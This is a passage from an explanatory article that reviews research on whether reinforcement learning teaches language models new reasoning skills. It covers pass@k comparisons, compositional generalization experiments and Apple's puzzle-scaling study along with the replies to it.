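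A model did most of this checking and could have been too lenient or too strict, but the researchers read doubtful cases themselves and confirmed the errors it had found. Their results still fit the selection view on some problem sets. On two easier sets, the base model caught up even under the stricter standard, and on Minerva the training brought no improvement.

Programs are harder to get right by luck, since they have to pass a series of tests. Yue and colleagues found that the starting models caught up with the trained ones in programming too. But Wen and colleagues found that another trained model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, stayed ahead of its starting model on most versions of a programming test, even at 1,024 attempts. The outcome apparently depends on how the model was trained.

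### Longer and broader training

When Yue and colleagues published their first results, Nathan Lambert objected that the training sets, MATH and GSM8K, were "not great for showing the fundamental limits of RL training", according to The Decoder. Yue replied that the study focused on models without a supervised warm-up, and that OpenAI's models probably had extra fine-tuning and distillation. However, a warm-up doesn't always change the result. One programming model in the study was trained from a model distilled from R1, and the distilled model still caught up with the trained version.

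The short training is a more serious problem. The model made about 460,000 attempts in the 450-step run, while R1-Zero, which is nearly a hundred times larger, made 5.3 million.

NVIDIA tested longer training directly with prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), described in its technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025). It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. When progress stalled, the researchers reset the drift penalty's reference copy so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. Average accuracy improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes a later version with more than 3,000 training steps and reports strong results on tasks where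 "base models always failed."

Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's developers, let the starting model attempt such tasks many more times. In one, the model has to color the 20 points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. The starting model solved 0% of these problems on the first attempt but 90% within 4,096 attempts. The trained model solved 88% on the first attempt and all of them within eight. On a puzzle called boxnet, the trained model still did better after 16,384 attempts, solving 49% of the problems while the starting model solved 35%.

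Such gains were uncommon. Across 3,404 questions, the starting model and the model trained for 3,000 steps both solved 2,388 and both failed 793. The trained model alone solved 48, and the starting model alone solved 175. Chance accounts for some of these differences, since a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may miss it on another run. But chance doesn't obviously explain why losses were more than three times as common as gains.

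The losses are awkward for a simple version of the selection view, too. Suppose training did nothing except make every correct solution $m$ times as probable relative to the wrong ones. If the base model solves a problem with probability $c$, the trained model would solve it with probability

$$\frac{mc}{1-c+mc}$$

With $c = 2\%$ and $m = 100$, that is 67%. Wu and colleagues show that this kind of change can never lower pass@k. But a real update reinforces only the solutions that happened to come up, and it changes parameters that the model uses for every problem. Strengthening a solution to one problem can therefore weaken the solution to another, and the model may forget it.

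Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, expect training to select abilities a model already has when attempts must be short, the set of problems is narrow and rewards depend only on the final answer. They report that a model trained with such rewards rarely solved problems it had failed 256 times before training. When they also rewarded progress during the solution, the model solved many of these problems. They argue that training can discover new strategies if it leads a model to combine skills it already has, such as solving and checking.

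More training of the same kind may not be enough. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of training steps, and the model stopped improving or got worse.

### Adding a few worked solutions

A problem that a model always fails gives GRPO nothing to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this by briefly teaching the model to solve such problems. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem, then picked ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that were just out of reach. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these twenty, then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the procedure three times.

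GRPO with the extra steps raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five models and three mathematics tests, while GRPO without them lowered it by 0.5. The untrained models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately, and the trained models solved 226 of them. But the number of unsolved problems fell by only 188, to 350, so the trained models must have failed on 38 problems that the untrained models had solved.

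These figures call for some caution. For one of the models, the paper counts 86 unsolved problems, although its pass@256 scores imply about 53. Another, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt before training. Wen and colleagues relied on this reasoning model to check mathematical working, so something about the test conditions, perhaps a length limit, probably held it back. Some of the gain from training may come from coping better with those conditions.

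Using the teacher's solutions is also a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to extend what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the untrained model and with ordinary GRPO, but not with a model that received only the teacher's solutions, so it is unclear how much of the expansion is due to reinforcement learning. Their results still suggest that a small amount of outside help can get a model past a limit it can't pass through its own attempts.

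### Gains from bad rewards

If a model already has an ability, even a poor reward might bring it out. Wu and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, as evidence that RLVR can benefit from noisy or spurious rewards. Setlur and Kumar describe similar gains in mathematics from rewarding a particular format, a confident answer or agreement with the model's most common answer.

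Random rewards provide the clearest evidence, because they contain no information about mathematics. On average they favor good and bad attempts equally, so they can't teach a model which methods work. If the model's accuracy still improves, something else in the training procedure must be strengthening habits it already had.

Setlur and Kumar point out that the gains appeared on MATH and on the AMC, an easier competition than AIME, and that they knew of no promising results on AIME or on HMMT, another hard competition. In the closest attempt, a model trained on its own judgments, but the training soon became unstable and did much worse than training with correct rewards. The results with bad rewards therefore show that selection can produce large gains on easier problems, but not that a model learns nothing more from good rewards.

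### Which tokens account for the gain

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the parts of a solution that make the difference. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then went back to the base model, changed how it generated text, and calculated how much of that gain each change recovered:

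$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy with the change} - 10.0}{19.3 - 10.0}$$

They began by sharpening the base model's own distribution. If reinforcement learning only makes probable solutions more probable, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Their method, power sampling, aims to choose each whole response with a probability proportional to

$$P_{\text{base}}(\text{response} \mid \text{problem})^4$$

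so that a response three times as probable as another becomes 81 times as probable. On the 2024 and 2025 problems, this gave accuracies of 9.6% and 13.8%. Simply taking the most probable token every time gave 16.7% and 13.3%, so power sampling brought no gain overall. On MATH, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain for three different base models.

This is evidence that the gain on hard problems is not only sharpening, but it isn't decisive. Power sampling has to search for probable responses by rewriting parts of a draft, and the search worked badly on long solutions. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. A better search might recover more of the gain.

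Next, the researchers ran the base model and the trained model side by side and compared their most probable next tokens at each position. If the tokens differed, they used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, they let the base model continue. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

All of these combined responses began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, so the researchers had the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself. Accuracy rose to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain. This is good evidence for the selection view. The word contains no mathematics, so the base model must already have been able to solve the additional problems, and the opening made it more likely to do so.

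The remaining changes show that the trained model's later choices matter more.

| Change to the base model | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Starts with "Alright" and takes its own most probable token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Takes the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
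| Has to write "Wait" at certain fixed points | 4.5% | less than 0% |

The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but inserting the word by rule cut accuracy by more than half. The trained model used it where there was something to check. In one successful response, it added two totals and then wrote "Wait" before considering whether it had counted anything twice.

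Training may have taught the model more than the 4% suggests. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 tokens chosen by the trained model. Each choice also affected what the base model wrote next, and the responses became nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Most importantly, the trained model had to process the problem and everything written so far to make each choice. When the base model made the choices at the same kind of position, most of the later benefit disappeared. A person who corrects one line in 25 of someone else's proof may need to understand the whole proof to know which line to change and what to write instead.

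The number of changed tokens therefore measures how much of the text changed, but it is a poor measure of how much knowledge went into the changes. Three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful responses were ordinary wording changes, and some probably made no difference. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the replacements one at a time, so the number that mattered could be well below 250.

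The experiment also complicates the evidence from pass@k. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The combination solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically reliable, but its lead over the base model might be due to chance. The trained model's choices may therefore be useful in ways that its own pass@256 doesn't show, because its attempts have also become less varied. Its 16 attempts at a problem had only about three distinct openings, compared with nearly 16 for the base model and 10 for the combination.

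### Knowing when to use a skill

Zhang and colleagues cite several studies that found backtracking and checking in base models. In one of these, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Constantin Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reasoning models mainly learn when to use such behaviors. The fixed "Wait" rules failed, which fits this conclusion, since the word helps only in the right place. A more direct test would keep only the trained model's reflective words, where the model put them, and compare them with the same number placed by a rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest this experiment but didn't run it.

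Learning when to use a skill can be a large part of learning mathematics. A student may know how to do a proof by induction but not recognize which problems call for one. Teaching the student to recognize them adds no new technique, yet most teachers would say the student now understands induction better. If reinforcement learning teaches a model something similar, the selection view may be right that the model gains no new techniques but still underestimate what it has learned.

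The effect also grows with the length of the problem. Suppose a solution requires 100 correct choices in a row. A base model that makes each one correctly 90% of the time finishes with probability

$$0.9^{100} \approx 0.003\%$$

or about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 99% per choice, the model succeeds 37% of the time. The base model could already make every individual choice, but even with 1,024 attempts it would have less than a 3% chance of completing the solution. At that point, the difference between selecting an old ability and gaining a new one is mostly a matter of definition.

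Outsiders can't make this comparison for the models that solved famous open problems, because their base models aren't public. Even if a base model wrote a correct proof once in 38,000 attempts, someone would still have to find it among the 37,999 failures. On a competition problem, the grader finds correct attempts by checking them against a list of answers. No such list exists for an open problem, so the ability to tell a promising step from a hopeless one matters there, and pass@k doesn't test whether the base model has it.

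## Whether training combines learned skills into new ones

Base models are trained on so much mathematics that outsiders can rarely tell which combinations of steps are new to them. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a task with made-up operations, so they know exactly what the model has been trained to do with them. They can teach each operation separately, hold back every problem that requires combining two of them, and then test the model on those problems. The tasks are artificial and most of the models are small, but a model can't solve the held-back problems by recalling a memorized solution.

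### Longer chains from better single steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built four small algebras with unfamiliar notation. In one of them, each element is a move along a line, and the distance is written in base 7 using the letters a to g for the digits 0 to 6. FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward, and BACK(ef) means 4 × 7 + 5 = 33 steps back. Together they make 30 steps back, which is 4 × 7 + 2, so the answer is BACK(ec). The other three algebras use rotor settings, knitting instructions and turns of a Rubik's cube. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single-operation problems, then tested them on 800 chains of two to five operations.

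If a model gets each step right independently of the others, its chance of completing a chain of $M$ steps is

$$P(\text{chain}) \approx p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_M$$

If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. Raising the success rate per step to 70% raises that probability to $0.7^5$, or about 17%. Making each step 2.3 times as reliable therefore makes the whole chain 69 times as likely to succeed.

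Whether such a gain counts as a new ability depends on where the researcher draws the line. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if it fails all 128 attempts, and as within its ability if it succeeds at least one time in eight. By this standard, training unlocked 22.6% of the problems that had been beyond the starting models, and the average success rate on those problems rose from zero to about 60%. Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. But consider a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt:

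$$(1-0.0024)^{128} \approx 73\%, \qquad 1-(1-0.0024)^{1000} \approx 91\%$$

The base model has about a 75% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. Researchers studying the same change could therefore disagree about whether training created the ability. One who stopped at 128 attempts would usually report that it did, while one who continued to 1,000 would usually find the ability in the base model.

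The researchers also tested each step of the chains separately, supplying the correct intermediate results. For most models, the product of these accuracies correlated strongly with success on the whole chain (0.69 to 0.96). Training also made Llama and Gemma worse at some operations they had already mastered, much like the forgetting that Wu and colleagues found after longer training.

### Teaching a model to nest functions

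The simplest kind of composition repeats one kind of operation. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could combine different operations. The researchers wrote 25 string-transforming functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighboring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in view. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, so it had to learn what each name meant.

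In the second stage, one copy of the model was trained by reinforcement learning on single functions. Another was trained the same way on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), where one function's output becomes the other's input. A third was trained on the same pairs by rejection fine-tuning, which means imitating its own correct attempts. The test problems used functions left out of the second stage. The table shows the percentage of problems each copy solved.

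| Second stage | One function | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | about 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | – | 64 | nearly 30 | about 15 |
| Imitating its own correct solutions to pairs | – | 15 | under 3 | – |

The compounding formula can't explain the first row, since it predicts that a model that gets 90% of single functions right should solve about 81% of pairs and 73% of triples. Yuan and colleagues had another model classify this copy's responses to three-function problems. More than half ignored the composition, and most of the rest misread it. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the responses no longer ignored the composition, and the most common failure was a mistake in applying one of the functions.

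Unlike in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, extra attempts didn't help the starting model catch up. On problems with five nested functions, a copy trained on both single functions and pairs was 4 points ahead of the starting model on the first attempt and about 25 points ahead after 1,024 attempts.

The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned only the simplest Countdown puzzles solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of string functions raised it to 35%, though neither training run included Countdown. A model that had practiced the pairs but had never learned basic Countdown failed completely.

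A less impressive explanation could account for some of this. Llama had probably been trained on many nested function calls in ordinary code. The first stage then fine-tuned it on about 116,000 solutions that each involved one function, which may have taught it to look for only one. Reinforcement learning on pairs could have undone that habit. The transfer to Countdown also fits this explanation, because the model had practiced only the simplest puzzles there too. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions provided, would help show whether the explanation is right.

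### Going forward and backward

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found much less evidence of new skills. Their problems used clock arithmetic modulo 11, with new symbols for the numbers in every problem. The model had to either compute the result from a starting number and a list of steps (evaluation) or find the starting number from the steps and the result (inversion).

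Suppose the model has to start with 7, add 3, add 10 and multiply by 4. Forward reasoning applies the steps in order. 7 + 3 is 10, 10 + 10 is 20, which wraps to 9, and 9 × 4 is 36, which wraps to 3. Backward reasoning calls the unknown result $x$ and undoes the steps. Multiplying by 3 undoes multiplying by 4, because 3 × 4 is 12, which wraps to 1. So

$$3x - 10 - 3 \equiv 7 \pmod{11}$$

which gives $3x \equiv 20 \equiv 9$ and again $x = 3$. Going backward is a detour here, but it is the natural way to do an inversion problem. If adding 3 and then 1 to an unknown number gives 3, the model can subtract 1 and then 3 to get −1, which is the same as 10.

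The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,048 solutions with two to five steps. They used only forward solutions for one copy, only backward solutions for another, and a randomly chosen strategy for each solution for a third. They then trained the copies with GRPO on problems with six to nine steps. The table shows percent accuracy on problems of that length before and after GRPO.

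| Strategies taught | Evaluation | Inversion | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 | 57.0 → 58.3 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 | 24.5 → 50.8 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 | 47.0 → 95.7 |

A model with one strategy became nearly perfect at the type of problem that suited it but stayed close to guessing on the other type, where a guess among the 11 possible answers is right about 9% of the time. Its overall accuracy was therefore between 50% and 60%. The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 training steps to work forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems. No model that had been shown only one strategy invented the other.

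This strongly supports the selection view, but selection doesn't fully explain even these results. The backward-only model had nothing to select from, yet its accuracy on inversion problems rose from 39% to 96%. It improved only when the training problems were longer than the demonstrations. When the training problems had two to five steps, its accuracy on long inversion problems fell to 26%.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also joined small problems into chains, with the answer to one part appearing in the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved accuracy on chains of three to five parts when the demonstrations included two-part chains, but brought no improvement when they didn't, even though the model had learned to do every part separately. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

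Other experiments have given mixed results. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write small programs and found that supervised fine-tuning instilled composition, while reinforcement learning only maintained it. Success depended on whether the examples required composition. Rotating a picture by 90 degrees twice, for instance, doesn't require it, because a single 180-degree rotation does the same. A handful of examples without such shortcuts was enough to teach composition, while ten times as many with shortcuts failed to.

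Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a network from scratch on chains of rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the network solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given far more attempts. Training it to imitate its own correct attempts helped at first and then stopped helping, much as in Yuan and colleagues' experiments. This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning is just a slower way of copying successes. One likely difference is that GRPO also makes wrong attempts less probable, so it directly discourages habits such as ignoring one of the functions.

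### Practicing skills separately or together

The result from Yuan and colleagues that separate practice isn't enough agrees with an earlier study of school and competition mathematics. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of skills without ever combining them, using 1,000 problems for each experiment. One pair consisted of finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial. The test then asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

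$$x^5 + x^3 - x^2 - 1 = (x^2+1)(x^3-1) \quad\text{and}\quad x^4 - 3x^2 - 4 = (x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

where the answer is $x^2 + 1$. Training produced large gains on the separate skills but little improvement on the combinations.

The model did even worse when a problem called for a new strategy. In training, it went case by case to count the words that can be made from a few given letters. The test asked for the number of words of length $n$ when there are three different letters and $n-1$ copies of each. Going case by case is impractical for a general $n$, but one can take the $3^n$ words possible with unlimited letters and subtract the three that would need $n$ copies of one letter, which gives $3^n - 3$. After training, accuracy on most problems of this kind was still close to zero. On one set, which involved the rank of a matrix, the model did unusually well before training and worse afterward.

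Yuan and colleagues point out that the OMEGA training never rewarded the model for combining anything. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on separate skills with training on composed problems, using common programming data structures such as lists and search trees. A separate-skill problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A composed problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both versions of the model had the same number of GRPO steps.

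Training a model on skills separately improved those skills but didn't reliably help it solve problems that combined them. Training on combined problems improved performance on those problems and usually on the separate skills too. The gap between the two methods was widest when the model had to work out several branches and then merge their results. Every version of the model was nearly perfect at the individual steps of these problems, but the accuracy of the version trained on separate skills soon fell to almost zero as the combined problems got larger.

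Given this last result, extra practice can't explain much of the gap. The model trained on composed problems did perform more operations in the same number of training steps, because each composed problem contains several, but all the models were already nearly perfect at the individual operations.

He and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. If a model's error rate on separate problems is $\varepsilon$, then

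$$P(\text{composed problem fails}) \le C\varepsilon$$

where $C$ is large if the composed problem leads to situations that were rare in practice. Suppose a 20-step problem presents the same mix of situations as the separate ones. Then $C$ is 20, and an error rate of 1% means that the model fails at most 20% of the time. Now suppose that one situation comes up in every composed problem but made up only 1% of the practice. The model could get that situation wrong every time, still score 99% in practice, and fail every composed problem. A merge is an extreme case, because separate practice may never include the choice the model faces there.

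### Joining real mathematics problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, joined easy problems from ordinary mathematics into harder ones and trained models on them. They did this because late in training, one of their models solved about 75% of its 12,000 training problems on every attempt, and a model learns nothing from such problems under GRPO. In one example, $X$ is the sum of the solutions of $|2n - 7| = 3$, $Y$ is 6 less than $X$, and $Y$ replaces a number in a second problem. The solutions are 5 and 2, so $X$ is 7 and $Y$ is 1.

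On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters was 69% accurate when trained on such pairs, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. By the compounding formula, accuracy on each problem would have to rise from about 74% to 89% to produce the smaller model's gain. That model may therefore have become better at passing results from one problem to the next, better at solving the individual problems, or both.

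Training on joined problems also improved accuracy on ordinary tests. With the same number of training problems, the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 27.3% instead of 23.3%, and the larger model's was 47.7% instead of 25.2%. To test whether the link between the problems mattered, the researchers trained the smaller model on several versions and averaged its accuracy over six tests.

| Training problems | Average accuracy |
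|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1% |
| Two problems side by side, with no link | 24.8% |
| Linked problems, with the first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Linked problems | 30.3% |

The model benefited only when it had to find the first answer itself and then use it. This is fairly good evidence that practice in combining skills caused the benefit, but supplying the answer also makes a problem easier, so difficulty may account for some of the difference.

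### Longer problems and new patterns

A model can solve a longer problem by repeating a familiar procedure, without combining skills in a new way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown puzzles to separate the ability to solve longer problems from the ability to combine skills. They grouped solutions by pattern, so that 9/3 + 1 and 8/2 + 5 both count as A/B + C. The usual way of generating puzzles heavily favors simple sums, but they made every pattern about equally common in training.

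Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. Given 32 attempts, the models then solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six. To test whether the models could also combine skills without longer puzzles, the researchers removed the pattern A/B + C from the training puzzles, along with every four-number pattern that extends it. The smallest model still learned to use A/B + C, and then its extensions.

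The base model could already write all the patterns missing from the training puzzles, but it very rarely did so for a puzzle that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. So training seems to have taught the model when a pattern would work. Venhoff and colleagues found the same kind of learning with backtracking, but here the model extended it to the missing patterns.

Some combinations were much harder than others with the same number of operations. One way to make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3 is

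$$8 \div (3 - 8 \div 3)$$

A model that writes this from left to right has to start dividing 8 before it has written the expression that makes the division sensible. When the smallest model divided one number by an expression containing the other three, it was right 61% of the time, compared with 77% when the three-number expression came first and 88% when both sides had two numbers. The largest model's accuracy varied less, at 80%, 83% and 91%. Supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of difficulty, so Park and colleagues attribute this one to reinforcement learning rather than to the puzzles. These differences are also a reason to treat the compounding formula as an approximation, since a step can be harder in one arrangement than another.

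### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models practiced. The OMEGA models, the models that He and colleagues trained on separate skills, and the copy that Yuan and colleagues trained on single functions never earned a reward for combining skills, and all did poorly on combinations. Wang and colleagues' models are the exception, but their chains repeated one kind of operation and had at most five steps, while He and colleagues' had up to 30. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 77% of five-step chains but only 21% of 30-step chains.

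That doesn't explain why Yuan and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues got conflicting results, since both rewarded combinations. The difference may come from where their training started. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs, the smallest possible combination, and their model could already solve about 5% of problems with three functions. It presumably solved more of the pairs, so GRPO had real successes to reinforce. Krishnamurthy and colleagues went straight from separate problems to chains of three to five parts, where their much smaller model may have had almost no real successes.

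Their model would still have been right by luck now and then, because there were only 11 possible answers. In a group of eight guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - (10/11)^8 \approx 53\%$$

so GRPO could often have reinforced whatever text happened to come before a lucky guess. Guessing a transformed string correctly is far less likely. If this explanation is right, reinforcement learning on two-part chains should teach the smaller model to compose without any demonstrations, at least if it sometimes solves such chains to begin with. If it still fails, the size of the model or the narrowness of its earlier fine-tuning would be a more likely cause.

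Researchers also use "composition" to mean different things. An expression like func_2(func_16(x)) states which skills to use and in what order. A Countdown puzzle provides the operations, but the model has to work out how to arrange them. The polynomial problem in OMEGA doesn't mention factoring, so the model has to see that a method for whole numbers has a counterpart for polynomials. The clearest successes are in tasks where the problem spells out the combination, while the unit distance proof depended on a connection that nobody had pointed out. The gains on AIME from joined problems are the closest these experiments come to showing that models can find such connections, because AIME problems don't state which methods to combine. However, the base models had probably read many similar problems.

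## Whether ability survives changes to the problem

Researchers can test robustness, one of the measurable signs of understanding, without knowing what was in a model's training data. They keep the logic of a problem, change its size, wording or symbols, and see whether the model still solves it.

Melanie Mitchell describes an early example from reinforcement learning in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). DeepMind trained a network to play the video game Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle from side to side to bounce a ball at bricks. The network got very high scores. But when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played dramatically worse. It had apparently learned which action to take for which pattern of pixels, but not general concepts such as "paddle" or "ball".

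Results for reasoning models are harder to interpret because a larger puzzle also needs a longer answer, and a picture may be harder to read than text.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known test changes only the size of a problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, used four puzzles:

- *Tower of Hanoi.* The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
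- *Checker jumping.* Red and blue checkers in a row have to change places by sliding and jumping.
- *River crossing.* Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- *Blocks world.* The player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a given arrangement.

The researchers used a program to replay every solution and see exactly where the solution first broke a rule. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1.

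On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On large ones, accuracy fell to about zero for both, though the reasoning models reached that point at a larger puzzle size.

The reasoning models also wrote more as the puzzles grew, but close to the size at which their accuracy collapsed, they began to write less, even though most were well below their token limits. The drop was clearest in o3-mini. When the researchers put a solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping, the models still failed at about the same sizes. Shojaee and colleagues find this notable because following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. They conclude that the models' problem-solving ability doesn't generalize beyond a certain complexity.

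### The replies to Apple

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote, and attributed the failures to the design of the tests. A complete list of Hanoi moves takes about ten tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens reaches its limit at about 13 disks. Some models also cut the list short deliberately, as when one wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." River crossings with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, but Apple counted models as failing them. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were too few trials to give a precise success rate.

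Shojaee and colleagues at Apple accepted some of this criticism and, in a revised version, dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the token limit doesn't explain the collapse, which began at seven or eight disks. Eight disks take only 255 moves, and the models typically made their first illegal move at around the fortieth. Lawsen agrees that the models fail well before the limit and suggests that they misjudge how much they can write. A replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also found that models had trouble at around eight disks and that output limits were only part of the reason.

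The success with programs is less impressive because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. A model that writes the program correctly has learned the method, but it may have learned the whole program from the web.

Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue", and added that it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results. He gave no scores, so it isn't clear whether the newer models have no such limit or just a higher one, as Kambhampati would expect.

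### One slip in a thousand moves

The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten disks need 1,023. By the compounding formula, a solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time finishes without an error with probability

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 36\%$$

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, which roughly squares the probability of success.

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99.9% of moves are right | Success if 99% of moves are right |
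|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% | practically 0% |

A solver can therefore go from usually succeeding to almost always failing within a few disks, even though its error rate per move never changes. R1's results look like this, with 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles solved and a collapse at nine disks. A ninth disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a steady error rate would square the success rate, leaving only about 3.3%. Such a collapse shows that the solver makes occasional mistakes, not that it lacks the method. Occasional mistakes would also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, since a solver that already knows the method can still make them.

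A steady error rate doesn't fully explain these failures, because the rate seems to rise with the size of the puzzle, even in the opening moves. Claude solved five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly, so its error rate on them must have been low. At a rate of 0.1% per move, it would have only a 5% chance of going wrong in the first 50 moves of a larger puzzle. But it failed before move 50 with 12 disks, though it got past move 100 with ten.

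Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that fits this better. In a long, repetitive task, a model has to pick out the few tokens that matter at each step from many similar ones. They suppose that its attention is always slightly off, that these small errors add up over the length of the text, and that the model writes a wrong token only when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. If there are two such directions, it simplifies to

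$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. Suppose a model is 99% accurate at some length. The formula gives 68% at twice that length, 25% at four times and 7% at eight times. Independent slips would give 98%, 96% and 92%. Since each disk roughly doubles the number of moves, accuracy would collapse within about three disks of being nearly perfect. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1, with about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. It generally fitted well, though it failed completely in one case.

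Accumulating errors don't explain why the models wrote less near the collapse. Training may never have rewarded long attempts at puzzles the models couldn't solve, so it wouldn't have taught them to keep going. That would be a quirk of training, as Bubeck suggests, and later training could remove it.

The length of the solution doesn't explain Claude's failure at river crossings either. It failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, although it could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of larger river crossings, which would support the retrieval view. But the Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed routine, whereas a river crossing requires the player to look ahead and check several constraints at every step. An unfamiliar puzzle with a routine as simple as the Tower of Hanoi's would be a fairer comparison.

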